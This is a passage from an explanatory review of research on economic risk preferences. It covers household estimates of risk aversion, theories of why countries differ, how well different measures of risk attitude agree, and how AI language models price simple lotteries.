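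Bouchouicha and Vieider consider the evidence for the first theory much stronger. In most rich countries, risk-tolerant people have fewer children, while in poor countries this link is weaker or absent. The correlation between risk tolerance and number of children was more negative where national income was higher (r = −0.43 across 76 countries). The theory also predicts that risk-tolerant people have more children in very poor societies. In the fitted model, this happens only below about 2,900 dollars per person, and only six countries were that poor. They found some positive correlations in poorer regions within countries, and they argue that nearly all countries had already begun the shift to smaller families.

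Age is a serious alternative explanation. Older people have had more time to have children and are less willing to take risks. In the same survey, the decline with age is steeper in safe, rich countries than in poor, dangerous ones. These facts would make the link between risk tolerance and number of children more negative in rich countries even if risk tolerance had no effect on how many children people have. Bouchouicha and Vieider controlled for education and income in this analysis, but not for age. Parenthood may also make people more cautious, which would reverse the causation. The fertility result is compatible with selection but isn't strong evidence for it.

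### How widely γ varies among real households

Researchers can estimate how much preferences themselves differ by inferring γ from people's decisions about their own money. Two large studies did this with insurance and savings decisions and got very different results.

*Estimating Risk Preferences from Deductible Choice* (Cohen and Einav, 2007) studied all 105,800 new customers of an Israeli car insurer between 1994 and 1999. Each customer chose a deductible, the part of any claim they would pay themselves. On the average menu, customers could pay 55 dollars more for the policy to lower the deductible by 182 dollars. A risk-neutral driver should do this only if they expect more than about 0.30 claims a year (55/182). Customers averaged 0.245 claims a year, but 18% paid for the lower deductible.

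These customers made 0.31 claims a year, compared with 0.23 for customers with the regular deductible, so Cohen and Einav estimated claim rates and absolute risk aversion together. They then multiplied absolute risk aversion by average annual income in Israel to get γ.

In *The Cross-Section of Household Preferences*, Calvet, Campbell and colleagues (2021) used Swedish government records of income and wealth from 1999 to 2007 for 298,646 households aged 40 to 60. They sorted the households into 4,264 groups by education, income risk, year of birth, initial wealth and initial investments. For each group, they ran a model of lifetime saving and investing with 2,760 combinations of preferences and kept the one that best matched the group's actual wealth and its share of risky assets. The Swedish figures below come from their May 2025 revision.

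| Position in the distribution | γ, Israeli drivers | γ, Swedish households |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.03 | 7.0 |
| Median | 0.37 | 7.5 |
| 75th percentile | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| 90th percentile | 39 | 9.0 |
| Mean | 97 | 7.7 |

The median Israeli driver would accept an even chance of winning 100 dollars or losing 99. A driver at the 90th percentile of risk aversion would risk at most about 78 dollars for the same prize. A small group of extremely cautious drivers pulls the mean above the 90th percentile, so an "average γ" of 97 describes very few drivers.

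The Israeli study probably overstates how precisely we can know this distribution. Most customers turned down the lower deductible, and someone who does so could easily have a γ of 0.03 or 3, so the figures for the lower half depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. Every γ in the Israeli column also depends on what counts as wealth, and would be ten times larger if wealth meant ten years' income rather than one. Like a γ estimated from ten-dollar bets, one estimated from a decision about 182 dollars may be useless for a pension.

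The estimates may also reflect the company's marketing or its mix of customers. Customers who joined in its fifth year had an estimated absolute risk aversion 98% lower than otherwise similar customers who joined in its first. Israelis' preferences are very unlikely to have changed that much in five years.

The Swedish spread, a standard deviation of only 0.97, is probably too narrow. Each estimate describes a whole group, typically of about 54 households, so it doesn't capture differences within the group. The study also leaves out households that own no risky financial assets outside their pensions, and many of these may be especially cautious.

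The level of the Swedish estimates is uncertain too. Calvet and colleagues reported a mean of 5.24 in their June 2021 version, and the mean changed between versions by more than twice the standard deviation across households in the later version. They also treat housing as a risky asset. Treating it as safe would have required a much higher γ, and they did not pursue this because they consider values above 10 implausible.

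These studies also complicate the idea that richer people take more risks. In Israel, drivers whose cars were worth twice as much had about 65% higher absolute risk aversion. Under log utility, doubling wealth would halve it. Most other signs of wealth were also associated with higher risk aversion. But a car's value is a poor measure of wealth, and the owner of an expensive car may have other reasons to want full cover.

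In Sweden, households with more wealth relative to their income held a smaller share of it in risky assets, but Calvet and colleagues' model estimates that they were less risk-averse (the correlation between risk aversion, γ, and initial wealth relative to income is −0.55). The model accounts for future pay. A 40-year-old with a steady salary and few savings can put most of those savings into shares because their future pay is a large, fairly safe asset. Someone who has already saved ten years' income has less of this protection. If wealthy households were as risk-averse as others, the model predicts that they would hold even less in risky assets than they do.

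In the same data, Swedish households exposed to background risk through volatile pay in their sector saved more, as theory predicts, but did not hold significantly less of their wealth in risky assets. Calvet and colleagues estimate that these households are less risk-averse (lower γ), perhaps because people who tolerate risk choose such jobs. If so, that choice can hide the effect of background risk on investment.

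### What the estimates assume about beliefs

Cohen and Einav's main model assumes that drivers know their own claim rates. Suppose a risk-neutral driver has the average rate of 0.245 but believes it is 0.31. This driver will pay for the lower deductible because they expect it to save money. An economist who knew the true rate and assumed that the driver did too would infer a γ above 10. When Cohen and Einav allowed drivers to be unsure of their own rates, the median γ fell from 0.37 to 0.08 and the mean from 97 to 61.

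The main Swedish model assumes that all households expect the same return on risky assets, 3.5 percentage points above the safe interest rate. In a simple one-period model without labour income, an investor puts a share μ/(γσ²) of their savings into risky assets, where μ is the expected extra return, σ is its standard deviation and γ is the investor's risk aversion. With the study's σ of 13.3%, an investor with γ = 4 who expects 3.5% puts in about half. An investor with γ = 8 who expects 7% puts in the same share. An economist who assumes that both expect 3.5% will estimate the second investor's γ as 4, half its true value.

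Calvet and colleagues also tried a version of their model in which households could have different expectations. The estimated differences in γ grew, because the expectations were used to explain saving and γ then had to be adjusted to match the investments. A version with different expectations but identical preferences fitted the data far worse, which suggests that preferences do differ between Swedish households. But the researchers had no data on what households believed, so they inferred expectations from the same financial decisions as γ.

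## Where do the differences between countries come from?

No explanation accounts for most of the differences in average risk taking between countries. Researchers have looked at the help people can expect from relatives, how long ago populations separated, how people's ancestors made a living, and what people have lived through themselves. All of these may matter, but with only about a hundred countries to compare, it is hard to tell how much each one does.

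### Family support as a cushion

In *Cross-National Differences in Risk Preference and Lay Predictions*, Hsee and Weber (1999) offered 99 students in Chicago and 110 in Shanghai hypothetical choices between sure amounts and coin flips. The Americans' choices imply that, on average, they valued a flip that paid 2,000 dollars or nothing at about 600 dollars. The Chinese students saw the same numbers in yuan, because students in both cities spent about 300 a month in their own currency. Their choices imply that they valued the flip at about 800 yuan, so they were less risk averse. Yet students in both countries predicted that Americans would take more risks.

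To explain differences in financial risk-taking between countries, Hsee and Weber proposed the cushion hypothesis: people who can count on relatives for money can afford to take larger risks. They argue that such support is more common in collectivist societies like China than in individualist ones like the United States.

A second experiment tested this with 66 students in Ohio and 65 in Shanghai, who chose between a savings account and a stock, between a safe and a provocative essay topic, and between two headache medicines. Relatives can lend money after a bad investment, but they can't change a bad grade or make a medicine work, so the hypothesis predicts a national difference only for the investment.

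| | Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, from 1 (most cautious) to 4 (boldest) | 2.26 | 2.63 |
| Essay | 2.34 | 2.42 |
| Medicine | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| Relatives who would help with money | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| Relatives who would give emotional support | 3.3 | 3.4 |

The results match the prediction, and the difference in investment was no longer significant once Hsee and Weber controlled for the number of relatives who would help with money. But the samples are small, and it isn't clear that the gap for investments is larger than the gap for essays.

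A more basic problem is that nobody in the investment question could lose money. The stock returned either 0% or 8%, and a year without interest is unlikely to make someone need their family's help. In the first experiment, too, the national difference was larger for gains than for losses. Family support could still matter indirectly by making a person's finances safer overall, but the results would support the hypothesis better if the difference were largest where people could lose a lot.

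### Different preferences or different perceptions?

If relatives will cover part of a loss, the same investment really is less risky for the investor. Chinese and American students could then have the same attitude to risk but face different risks. Weber and Hsee (1998), in *Cross-cultural Differences in Risk Perception*, tested this with a simple model of the price a person will pay for an investment:

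price = V − bR.

V is the investment's value to the person, R is how risky it seems to them, and b is how much they dislike that perceived risk. A higher price can come from a lower R or a lower b.

Students in four countries priced 12 hypothetical investments and rated the riskiness of each from 0 to 100. The investments paid 682 dollars on average. Americans offered an average of 320 dollars and rated the risk at 52, while Chinese students offered 487 dollars and rated it at 42. 76% of the Americans and 67% of the Chinese students offered less for investments they considered riskier. Weber and Hsee conclude that the countries differ in how people perceive risk but hardly at all in people's attitude to it.

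The first half of this conclusion has better evidence than the second. The estimated effect of perceived risk on price was more than twice as large for Americans as for Chinese, and the differences between countries were close to significant. It is also unclear whether a rating of 42 means the same in Shanghai as in Ohio, and students may rate an investment as less risky because they like it.

The distinction matters to an adviser because a client with a reliable family may be right to take more risk, but advising that would be harmful to someone with the same preferences and no one to turn to.

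### Does the cushion explain more than one comparison?

The hypothesis began as an explanation of why Chinese people take more risks than Americans. That may not be true in general, because the Global Preference Survey (GPS) found the opposite.

Data from other countries provide some support. Falk and colleagues report a correlation of 0.34 between the strength of family ties and risk taking across 49 countries. If the countries were independent observations, the true correlation could plausibly lie between 0.07 and 0.57. Strong family ties are also more common in poorer countries, which tend to be more risk tolerant for reasons that may be unrelated to family.

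Comparisons within one country avoid many of these problems. *Does Farming Culture Shape Household Financial Decisions?* (Zeng and Yu, 2024) used survey data on more than 90,000 Chinese households to compare regions by how much rice people had grown there in the past, since rice farming required close cooperation. Households in traditional rice regions were more likely to invest in financial markets and less likely to buy insurance, as we would expect if relatives and neighbours already help with losses. They were also more likely to buy lottery tickets, which this support doesn't explain, because a ticket costs too little for its buyer to need help if it loses.

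Trust is another possible reason for the investments. According to a summary of the study on VoxChina, a website about research on China's economy, people in rice regions trust others more, and trusting people think they are less likely to be cheated. This difference in beliefs would encourage investment even without family support.

Cautious people may also seek out support. *The Yeoman's Portfolio*, which infers the risk preferences of American farmers between 1889 and 1929 from the crops they planted, found that more risk-averse farmers were more likely to join local risk-sharing institutions. Simply comparing people with and without such support could therefore understate how much it increases their willingness to take risks.

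### How long ago populations separated

Becker, Enke and Falk (2020) look much further back in *Ancient Origins of the Global Variation in Economic Preferences*, to when modern humans left Africa some 50,000 to 60,000 years ago. Groups repeatedly split off to settle new places. After each split, the groups had different experiences and their gene pools drifted apart.

The model treats these influences as random shocks that add up over time. Suppose that in every period each population's willingness to take risks rises or falls by 1 with equal probability. Until two populations separate, they receive the same shocks and remain identical. One period after they separate, the expected gap between them is 1. After four periods it is about 2.2, and after a hundred about 11. The model predicts that the gap tends to grow, but not which population will be more willing to take risks.

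To test this, the researchers formed all 2,850 possible pairs of the 76 GPS countries and estimated

|pᵢ − pⱼ| = α + βdᵢⱼ + country effects + error.

The left side is the gap in average risk taking between countries i and j. The ancestral distance dᵢⱼ combines two measures of genetic distance and two of linguistic distance. Both kinds of distance tend to grow after populations separate, so they roughly indicate how long ago that happened. The country effects account for countries that differ from all the others. If Mexico differed greatly from all other countries, for example, that difference would be part of Mexico's country effect and would not be attributed to its distance from any one of them.

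For risk taking, β was 0.14 (standard error 0.07), just significant at the 5% level. When the ancestral distance between two countries is one standard deviation (SD) larger, the gap in their risk taking is on average larger by 0.14 of the SD of such gaps. That is only about 0.04 SD of individual scores, while the typical gap between two countries is roughly 0.34 SD. Ancestral distance accounts for at most about 2% of the variation in the gaps.

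The effect is small but fairly robust. Becker, Enke and Falk got the same 0.14 after controlling for differences in income, institutions, geography and climate. When they compared 82 language groups instead of countries, the figure was 0.19. Their overall results for the GPS preferences were also similar when they used only the hypothetical choices, so differences in how cultures use rating scales probably don't explain those results.

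They also compared migrants from different countries who live in the same country, and found a smaller effect of about 0.06 for risk taking. These migrants share the same laws and economy, so these can't fully explain the effect. However, each pair of migrant groups contained only ten people on average, or about five per group. The random error in an average of five people is more than 0.4 SD, which is larger than most real differences between countries and makes the effect look smaller than it is.

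Genetic distance in this study mainly measures how long ago populations split, so the result is not evidence that genes cause the differences. Populations that split long ago also differ in history, customs and surroundings, all of which could affect risk preferences. Becker, Enke and Falk don't try to separate genetic from environmental causes, which they consider misguided because genes and environments interact over long periods.

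The researchers also tested whether the boldest people left each time a population split. If they did, populations whose ancestors migrated further from East Africa should be more willing to take risks. The researchers found no significant relationship between migration distance and risk taking.

### How people's ancestors made a living

A theory about livelihoods can predict in which countries people should be bolder, not just that countries differ. Cai, Gangadharan and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Does a sea fishing legacy explain differences in risk attitudes?* that sea fishing rewarded people who were willing to take risks.

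Suppose a family can either earn 100 on land or fish at sea, with a 60% chance of earning 200 and otherwise nothing. Fishing pays 120 on average, so families that accept the risk tend to become richer and, over generations, more numerous. If the chance of success is only 40%, fishing pays 80 on average and cautious families do better. The argument depends on boats failing independently. If a single storm could ruin every fishing family, the risk-takers could die out even if fishing paid more on average.

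Cai and colleagues combined the GPS with records of how much ethnic groups had once relied on fishing. People in countries with a stronger fishing tradition were more willing to take risks, and this held after controls for climate, soil, inland water, continent and national income. Fishing was not significantly related to the other five GPS preferences, so it is less likely to be a proxy for a general difference between countries.

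People's preferences today can't have influenced how their ancestors found food. But something else, such as a long history of overseas trade, could have encouraged both fishing and risk-taking. The database behind the study also covers more than 100 ancestral characteristics. If researchers tested 100 characteristics that had no relation to risk-taking, about five would appear significant at the 5% level by chance. Cai and colleagues had a specific reason to look at fishing, but their result needs confirmation from data other than country averages.

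UCLA Anderson Review describes research that links the legacy of herding to longer conflicts. The research also uses the GPS to examine attitudes to revenge, which are a different preference from risk taking.

### What parents pass on

Ancient conditions can matter now only if each generation passes something on to the next. Becker, Enke and Falk cite evidence that children's risk attitudes resemble their parents', and twin studies suggesting that the resemblance is partly genetic. But they argue that the transmission rates in twin studies are far too low to explain differences that go back thousands of years. If children kept 30% of their parents' distance from the world average, only about 0.2% of the original distance would remain after five generations. Something the whole community shares, such as its customs or environment, would have to maintain the difference.

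Country differences seem to last across generations. When Becker, Enke and Falk compared GPS respondents under 40 with older ones, the average correlation between the two groups' country averages was 0.91 across the preferences measured. Young people may have learned their attitudes from older ones, or both groups may be responding to the same conditions.

The children of immigrants help to separate these possibilities because they grow up in one country with parents from another. In *Cultural Origins of Risk Taking in Financial Markets*, Ek, Gokmen and Majlesi (2025) study how immigrants' children in Sweden invest and relate this to attitudes to risk in their parents' home countries. Because these children all face the same Swedish taxes, pensions and banks, the comparison can show that family background matters, but not whether parents pass on their attitudes through upbringing or genes.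 Emigrants may also be bolder than the people who stay behind.

Differences between societies appear early in life. *The Developmental Origins of Risk and Time Preferences Across Diverse Societies* (Amir, Jordan and colleagues, 2019) found that children in India, the United States and Argentina were more risk-seeking than Shuar children, whose communities in Amazonian Ecuador live by foraging and small-scale farming. The researchers interpret this as evidence that preferences adapt to the environment. It also shows that people in poorer societies are not always more willing to take risks.

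*The Development of Risk Attitudes and their Cultural Transmission* (Pérez Velilla, Beheim and Smaldino, 2025) uses mathematical models to study how people combine their own experience with what earlier generations teach them. In these models, relying on inherited knowledge works especially well in dangerous environments, because a person who tests every danger personally may not survive to learn from it. Inherited knowledge could keep a community cautious long after the danger has passed. The life-history account of ageing, by contrast, predicts that danger makes people bolder.

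### Crises, disasters and violence

Preferences can also change within a lifetime. Shigeoka's *Longterm Consequences of Growing Up in a Recession on Risk Preferences* uses regional differences in Japan's economic conditions. Men who experienced a severe downturn in their youth were more risk averse as adults. They were also less likely to be self-employed and stayed longer in their jobs.

Studies of disasters have found opposite effects on risk preferences. In two studies cited in Becker and colleagues' 2026 review, Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe (2018) found that men in areas where Japan's 2011 earthquake was more intense became more willing to take risks, while Cassar, Healy and von Kessler (2017) found that the 2004 tsunami made people in Thailand more risk averse.

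Studies of exposure to violence have had similarly mixed results. Voors and colleagues (2012) found that people in Burundi who had been exposed to violence were more risk-seeking. In Afghanistan, Callen and colleagues (2014) found that exposure strengthened the preference for certainty among people who were first asked to recall a frightening event.

Some of these differences may come from changes in wealth. Someone who has lost most of their savings may refuse a gamble they would once have accepted, even if their γ hasn't changed. The people who remain in a damaged area may also differ from those who left.

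Beliefs can change as well. *The role of experience in climate adaptation* (Ding, Robinson and Balcombe, 2025) found that Chinese farmers who had suffered production damage became more averse to losses but also more optimistic about their own risk of loss. Greater loss aversion should make insurance more attractive, while greater optimism should make it less so. A researcher who only observed whether these farmers bought insurance might wrongly conclude that the damage had not affected them.

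### Too few independent countries

The 2,850 country pairs in the study of ancestral distance come from only 76 countries, so an error in Nigeria's average, for example, affects all 75 pairs that include it. Becker, Enke and Falk adjusted their standard errors for this, which is one reason the result for risk taking is only just significant despite the large number of pairs.

The countries are also not independent of one another. Neighbours often share a climate, a religion, related languages and a colonial past, so ten countries in one region may provide little more evidence than two or three. The correlation of 0.34 for family ties is significant at the 5% level if all 49 countries are independent, since the threshold is then about 0.28. If they contain only as much information as 20 independent countries, the threshold rises to about 0.44 and the correlation is no longer significant.

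Researchers can also easily find a plausible cause for any regional pattern. Risk taking is highest in sub-Saharan Africa, so almost anything that distinguishes that region from Europe will correlate with risk taking, whether or not it has any effect. Researchers can control for region, but that leaves only the smaller differences between countries in the same region.

Researchers can't solve this by adding more countries, because there are only about 200. They can instead compare the children of immigrants, or regions of one country, whose surroundings are more alike. Historical estimates like those for American farmers could eventually show whether a community's attitudes changed before or after its economy did, which a survey from 2012 can't show.

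## Does a person have one stable risk preference?

The evidence only partly supports the idea that a person has one stable risk preference. People's ratings of their own willingness to take risks share a common core that is fairly stable over the years. But these ratings poorly predict how the same people choose between gambles, or how much they drink and smoke. An adviser or an AI can learn useful things about someone's attitude to risk, but researchers have not found a single number that covers all of a person's decisions.

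Bagaïni and colleagues ran the largest test of whether a person has one stable risk preference. They gathered 358 measures from 33 long-running surveys, which they divided by country into 57 samples with 579,114 respondents in total. They checked whether people ranked in the same order when they answered the same question again, and whether different measures ranked them in the same order.

### Stability over time

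Stability here refers only to how people rank relative to one another. If everyone became more cautious with age at the same rate, their ranking would not change, and the measure would count as perfectly stable.

Two sets of answers from the same people can differ because of random error or because the people have changed. Bagaïni and colleagues separated these with a model in which the correlation between answers given t years apart is

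r = rel × (1 − change × (1 − sᵗ)).

The reliability, rel, is the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. "Change" is the share of these reliable differences that can shift over time, and s is how stable the differences that can shift are from one year to the next. At t = 0 nobody has had time to change, so the correlation equals the reliability.

The estimated reliability was 0.61 for propensity measures, 0.60 for frequency measures and 0.25 for behavioural measures. About three quarters of the variance in a typical behavioural score is therefore noise. Frequency measures varied most by area of life, from 0.18 for ethical behaviour to 0.91 for smoking. Behavioural measures ranged from 0.21 for insurance choices to 0.33 for investment choices. Even the most reliable of them scored below the least reliable propensity measures, self-ratings about work, at 0.52.

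The low figure for tasks seems to arise because lottery choices are much noisier than self-ratings, not because the preferences behind them change much faster. Mata and colleagues found that answers five years apart correlate at about 0.5 for self-ratings and about 0.2 for lottery choices. Dividing each correlation by the matching reliability gives about 0.8 for both. The calculation is rough because the two analyses used different data and the 0.2 is very uncertain.

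Repeating a measure can reduce noise. If errors on different days are unrelated, an adviser would have to give a client a typical task on about five different days to get a score as reliable as one self-rating. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about twelve rounds of the task or three self-ratings.

Some of this "noise" may, however, be real change in how people approach risk. In *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation* (Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues, 2025), people made similar paid choices twice in one survey, and error accounted for only 25% to 35% of the variance. *How serious is the measurement error problem in risk aversion tasks* puts the figure at about 50% for four tasks, also within one session. Both are well below the 75% in the long-running surveys. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap, but a person may also approach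 risk one way throughout an afternoon and another way a year later. The model for the long-running surveys treats such short-lived differences as random error.

### Do different measures agree?

Across all pairs of measures, the average correlation was 0.17. The table shows Bagaïni and colleagues' averages by kind of measure. The last column roughly corrects for noise by dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

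| Pair of measures | Average correlation | After correction for noise |
|---|---|---|
| Two propensity measures | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Two frequency measures | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Two behavioural measures | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Propensity and behavioural | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Propensity and frequency | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Frequency and behavioural | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Correlations between different kinds of measure are around 0.1 or lower, apart from the 0.15 between self-ratings and tasks. A correlation of 0.1 means that one measure accounts for 1% of the variance in the other. If scores on both follow bell curves and we pick two people at random, the one who scores higher on the first measure also scores higher on the second 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the measures were unrelated. Under the same assumption, about 24% of the boldest fifth on one measure are also in the boldest fifth on the other, compared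 with 20% if the measures were unrelated.

Even the correlation of 0.41 among self-ratings is modest. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, a 2025 study of three other measures, gives the usual standard for two measures of the same thing as at least 0.5. At 0.41, two self-ratings rank a random pair of people in the same order 63% of the time.

Noise could explain why measures of risk preference disagree, so Bagaïni and colleagues tested whether pairs of more reliable measures agree better. Reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in agreement, compared with 11.2% for whether two measures covered the same area of life and 7.5% for whether they were of the same kind. They conclude that noise is not the main reason for the disagreement.

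The argument that noise doesn't explain the low correlations between measures is convincing for frequency measures. People report their smoking very consistently, yet frequency measures hardly correlate with anything else. The argument is less convincing for tasks, because the test checks whether noise explains why some pairs of measures correlate more than others. If every measure were equally noisy, noise could halve all the correlations without explaining any of the differences between them.

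Asking people everything twice gives a more direct answer. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, developed a method for this, which assumes that the errors in a person's two answers are unrelated. Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, applied it to 4,282 working adults in the Netherlands:

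| Pairs compared | Raw correlations | Corrected correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Two paid tasks | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.88 |
| Two self-ratings | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.53 to 0.94 |
| A paid task and a self-rating | 0.09 to 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.39 |

Noise therefore hides much of the agreement between similar measures, but self-ratings and paid choices still agree little after correcting for it. Chapman and colleagues used the same method on a representative American sample and found a corrected correlation of only 0.13 between the general self-rating and paid choices.

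The tasks also have to be fairly alike. Three of the four Dutch tasks were lists of choices between lotteries or sure amounts. Frey and colleagues used a more varied set, in which people inflated a simulated balloon that might burst or turned over cards that might lose them money. The average correlation between different tasks was 0.08. The average correlation between results on the same task six months apart was 0.46, so correcting for noise would raise the 0.08 only to about 0.17.

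### One general factor, several traits, or neither?

Researchers interpret this pattern in three ways. Frey and colleagues argue that people have a general risk preference along with separate attitudes to particular areas of life. They gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin, and fitted a model of the form

score = a × R + b × F + remainder.

R is a general factor that can affect every measure. F is unrelated to R and affects only a few measures, such as those about health. Someone with a high R tends to report more risk-taking in every area, while someone with a high health factor smokes and drinks more than their R alone would predict. The model includes separate factors for health, money, recreation, traffic and work, plus one for impulsivity and one for choices between lotteries.

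The model explained only 31% of the variance in all 39 measures, whereas similar models explain about 50% of the variance in intelligence tests. R accounted for 61% of the explained variance, or about 19% of the total. R was very stable, though. When 109 participants repeated everything six months later, their R scores correlated at 0.85 with their original scores, compared with an average of 0.68 for single propensity measures.

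R may be broader than risk preference, because more than half of the 39 measures were propensity measures, and some of these were scales of impulsivity or thrill-seeking. R may also partly reflect how people like to describe themselves. That can't be all it reflects, because it also accounted for some of the differences in reported behaviour such as smoking. But it explained little or none of the variation in people's choices in the tasks.

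Another interpretation is that "risk preference" is one name for several traits. Even in decisions about money, two people who value a coin flip equally can differ in prudence and temperance, which a task with a single coin flip doesn't measure. Suppose someone has to face a coin flip to win or lose 1,000 euros in either a high-income year or a low-income year. A prudent person prefers the high-income year, and in standard models saves more when future income is uncertain. A temperate person prefers to face two unrelated risks separately rather than at once. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, argue that standard measures of risk aversion may predict behaviour poorly because they leave out both traits.

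The most sceptical view is that people often have no settled risk preference and form one when asked. The way researchers present a gamble does affect what people choose. In some experiments people read the odds, and in others they learn them by drawing repeated samples. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* reports that the share of people choosing a risky option over a safe one differs by 18.7 percentage points on average between the two methods. When both options are risky, the gap is 7 points.

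Part of that gap comes from information rather than preference. If a prize has a 5% chance, someone who draws ten samples has a 60% chance of never seeing it, and people who never see it may reasonably ignore it. A change in average risk-taking also doesn't show that the ranking of individuals changes, since everyone could become bolder by the same amount.

Frey and colleagues' lottery factor is better evidence for the sceptical view. Combining several tasks should have averaged out much of the noise and made the factor more stable than a single task, but its retest correlation was not much higher. People may therefore have approached the lotteries consistently on one day but differently six months later.

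No single interpretation fits all the evidence. Self-ratings have a retest correlation of 0.85, which is hard to explain if people invent them on the spot. They seem best explained by a general factor plus specific factors for each area of life. Smoking, drinking and reckless driving look more like separate habits with separate causes. We can't yet tell whether people's choices in gambles reflect a narrow but lasting preference or a response to the task.

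### Self-ratings or paid choices?

Some evidence from behaviour outside the laboratory favours self-ratings. Bokern and colleagues compared self-ratings and paid tasks with seven kinds of behaviour, most of them taken from official Dutch records of savings, investments, debt and self-employment. Every self-rating was significantly related to at least six of the seven, while no paid task was related to more than three. People who scored one standard deviation (SD) higher on willingness to take financial risks were 11 percentage points more likely to own investments, on a base of about 30%. The tasks still did poorly after the researchers corrected for noise, and there was little evidence that this was because the tasks were too complicated.

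Using official records avoids the problem that people who exaggerate their boldness may also exaggerate their behaviour. But the wealth records date from January 2020 and the survey from May and June of that year, so the direction of causation is as unclear as it was for self-employment in the Global Preference Survey (GPS). Mata and colleagues cite studies in which self-reports and reports by acquaintances predicted later drug use and financial security, although some of these studies measured related traits such as self-control rather than risk preference.

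Economists who prefer paid choices argue that only these have a clear meaning. A researcher can calculate a range for a person's relative risk aversion (γ) from a paid choice with known stakes and odds, given an assumption about the person's wealth, but not from a self-rating of 7 out of 10. Chapman and colleagues also found that self-rated risk-takers smoked and binge drank more, but exercised more and ate more fruit and vegetables too, an odd pattern for a pure measure of risk tolerance.

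In their analysis of gender, American men rated their willingness to take risks 0.34 SD higher than otherwise similar women did. If self-ratings were just a noisy version of paid choices, this gap should disappear between men and women who make the same choices, but it was still 0.35 SD. The gap in self-ratings therefore doesn't measure how much men and women differ in their willingness to gamble for money.

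Chapman and colleagues point out that even if two measures correlate at 0.9, one can correlate at +0.22 with a third characteristic and the other at −0.22. Self-ratings and gambles correlate at only 0.13, so there is very little reason to expect a finding about self-ratings to hold for gambles.

They also ranked American states by both measures and found almost no agreement between the two rankings. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they included states with as few as 25 respondents, and random error in samples that small would hide much of any real agreement.

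All this assumes that paid choices are the correct standard. Chapman and colleagues openly make that assumption, but Kosfeld and colleagues doubt it. People in these studies also used shortcuts when making paid choices. Chapman and colleagues found that many respondents, especially those with lower cognitive ability, rate themselves 0, 5 or 10, but that equally crude answers are about as common in lists of paid choices.

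In the Dutch results, self-ratings predicted what people do better than paid choices did. Paid choices are more useful for estimating what someone would give up to avoid a specified risk, provided that the stakes are similar to those in the real decision, and stakes of 20 euros rarely are.

Pension funds already face this problem. *Measuring individual pension plan participants' risk aversion* compared two lottery-based methods with a tool called the Pension Builder. The tool showed higher average risk aversion than either lottery method, and results from the three methods correlated weakly. The differences were large enough to matter for how a fund should invest, so the same saver could get a different portfolio if the fund chose a different method. An adviser would do better to ask about the decision at hand, using realistic amounts and on more than one occasion. If the client later has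 to decide about a risky operation, the adviser would do better to ask again than to reuse the pension answers.

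## What risk attitudes do current AI systems show?

Current AI systems don't share one default risk attitude. When researchers ask them to price simple lotteries, many recent models give the average payoff with no discount for risk, which few people do. When the same kind of model advises a household on investing, it recommends a conventional mix of assets that a risk-neutral investor would find far too cautious. The answer also depends more on the model than on the user's country.

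### Pricing lotteries

*Artificial Finance* (Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok, 2025) put 14 questions from the 53-country INTRA survey to seven models, 100 times each. Five of the models were from OpenAI, including GPT-4o and o1, and the other two were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Eight of the questions asked for the highest price the model would pay to play a lottery or to avoid one. The table shows the prices for four of these questions, in dollars.

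| Question | Average gain or loss | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for a 10% chance of winning 100 | 10 | 10 | about 3 |
| Price for a 60% chance of winning 100 | 60 | 60 | about 15 |
| Price for a 60% chance of winning 10,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | about 180 |
| Price to avoid a 60% chance of losing 100 | 60 | 60 | about 32 |

*(For models, the median across the seven. For people, the average of the national medians, calculated from the study's combined figures.)*

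On all eight questions, the median model's price was exactly the average gain or loss, although the prompt said that no calculation was needed. Pricing at the average explains both why the models pay far more than people for the same ticket and why they pay about twice as much for insurance, so neither "bold about gains" nor "cautious about losses" describes them well.

The human prices are a poor benchmark, though, because few students could pay $6,000 for a lottery ticket, whatever their risk preference, and the price someone offers also reflects loss aversion.

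Two other questions asked how much the model would have to win on a coin flip to accept a possible loss. For a loss of 25 dollars, the median answer across models was a gain of 25 dollars, which shows no loss aversion. For a loss of 100 dollars, it was 175 dollars. This difference may not reflect a change in attitude, because the prompt that Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok print for the 100-dollar question mistakenly describes both outcomes as losses.

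### Why Tanzania?

When Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok grouped models and countries by how similar their answers were, the models clustered together, and Tanzania was the only country in their cluster. They suggest that the models may have absorbed local values because AI companies hire many people in East Africa to rate and label text. They cite reports about Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI, but concede that nobody can establish a causal link without access to the training data.

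The explanation is weak because labelling text as toxic teaches a model little about what to pay for a lottery ticket. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini also gave nearly the same prices as the OpenAI models, and OpenAI's use of contractors can't explain that similarity.

A simpler explanation is that the models calculated average payoffs, which would make them resemble whichever country named the highest prices. The dimension that best separated the models and Tanzania from other countries consisted mainly of the eight lottery questions, so Tanzanian students probably named unusually high prices. The students may have been risk tolerant, as people in several African countries are in other studies, or may have understood the question differently. Either way, the result doesn't show that AI systems have a Tanzanian attitude to risk.

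### Reasoning and conversational models

Not every model makes risky choices by calculating. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 Americans choices between pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the two options, whether the outcomes were gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice. Some prompts stated the odds, and others showed a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs.

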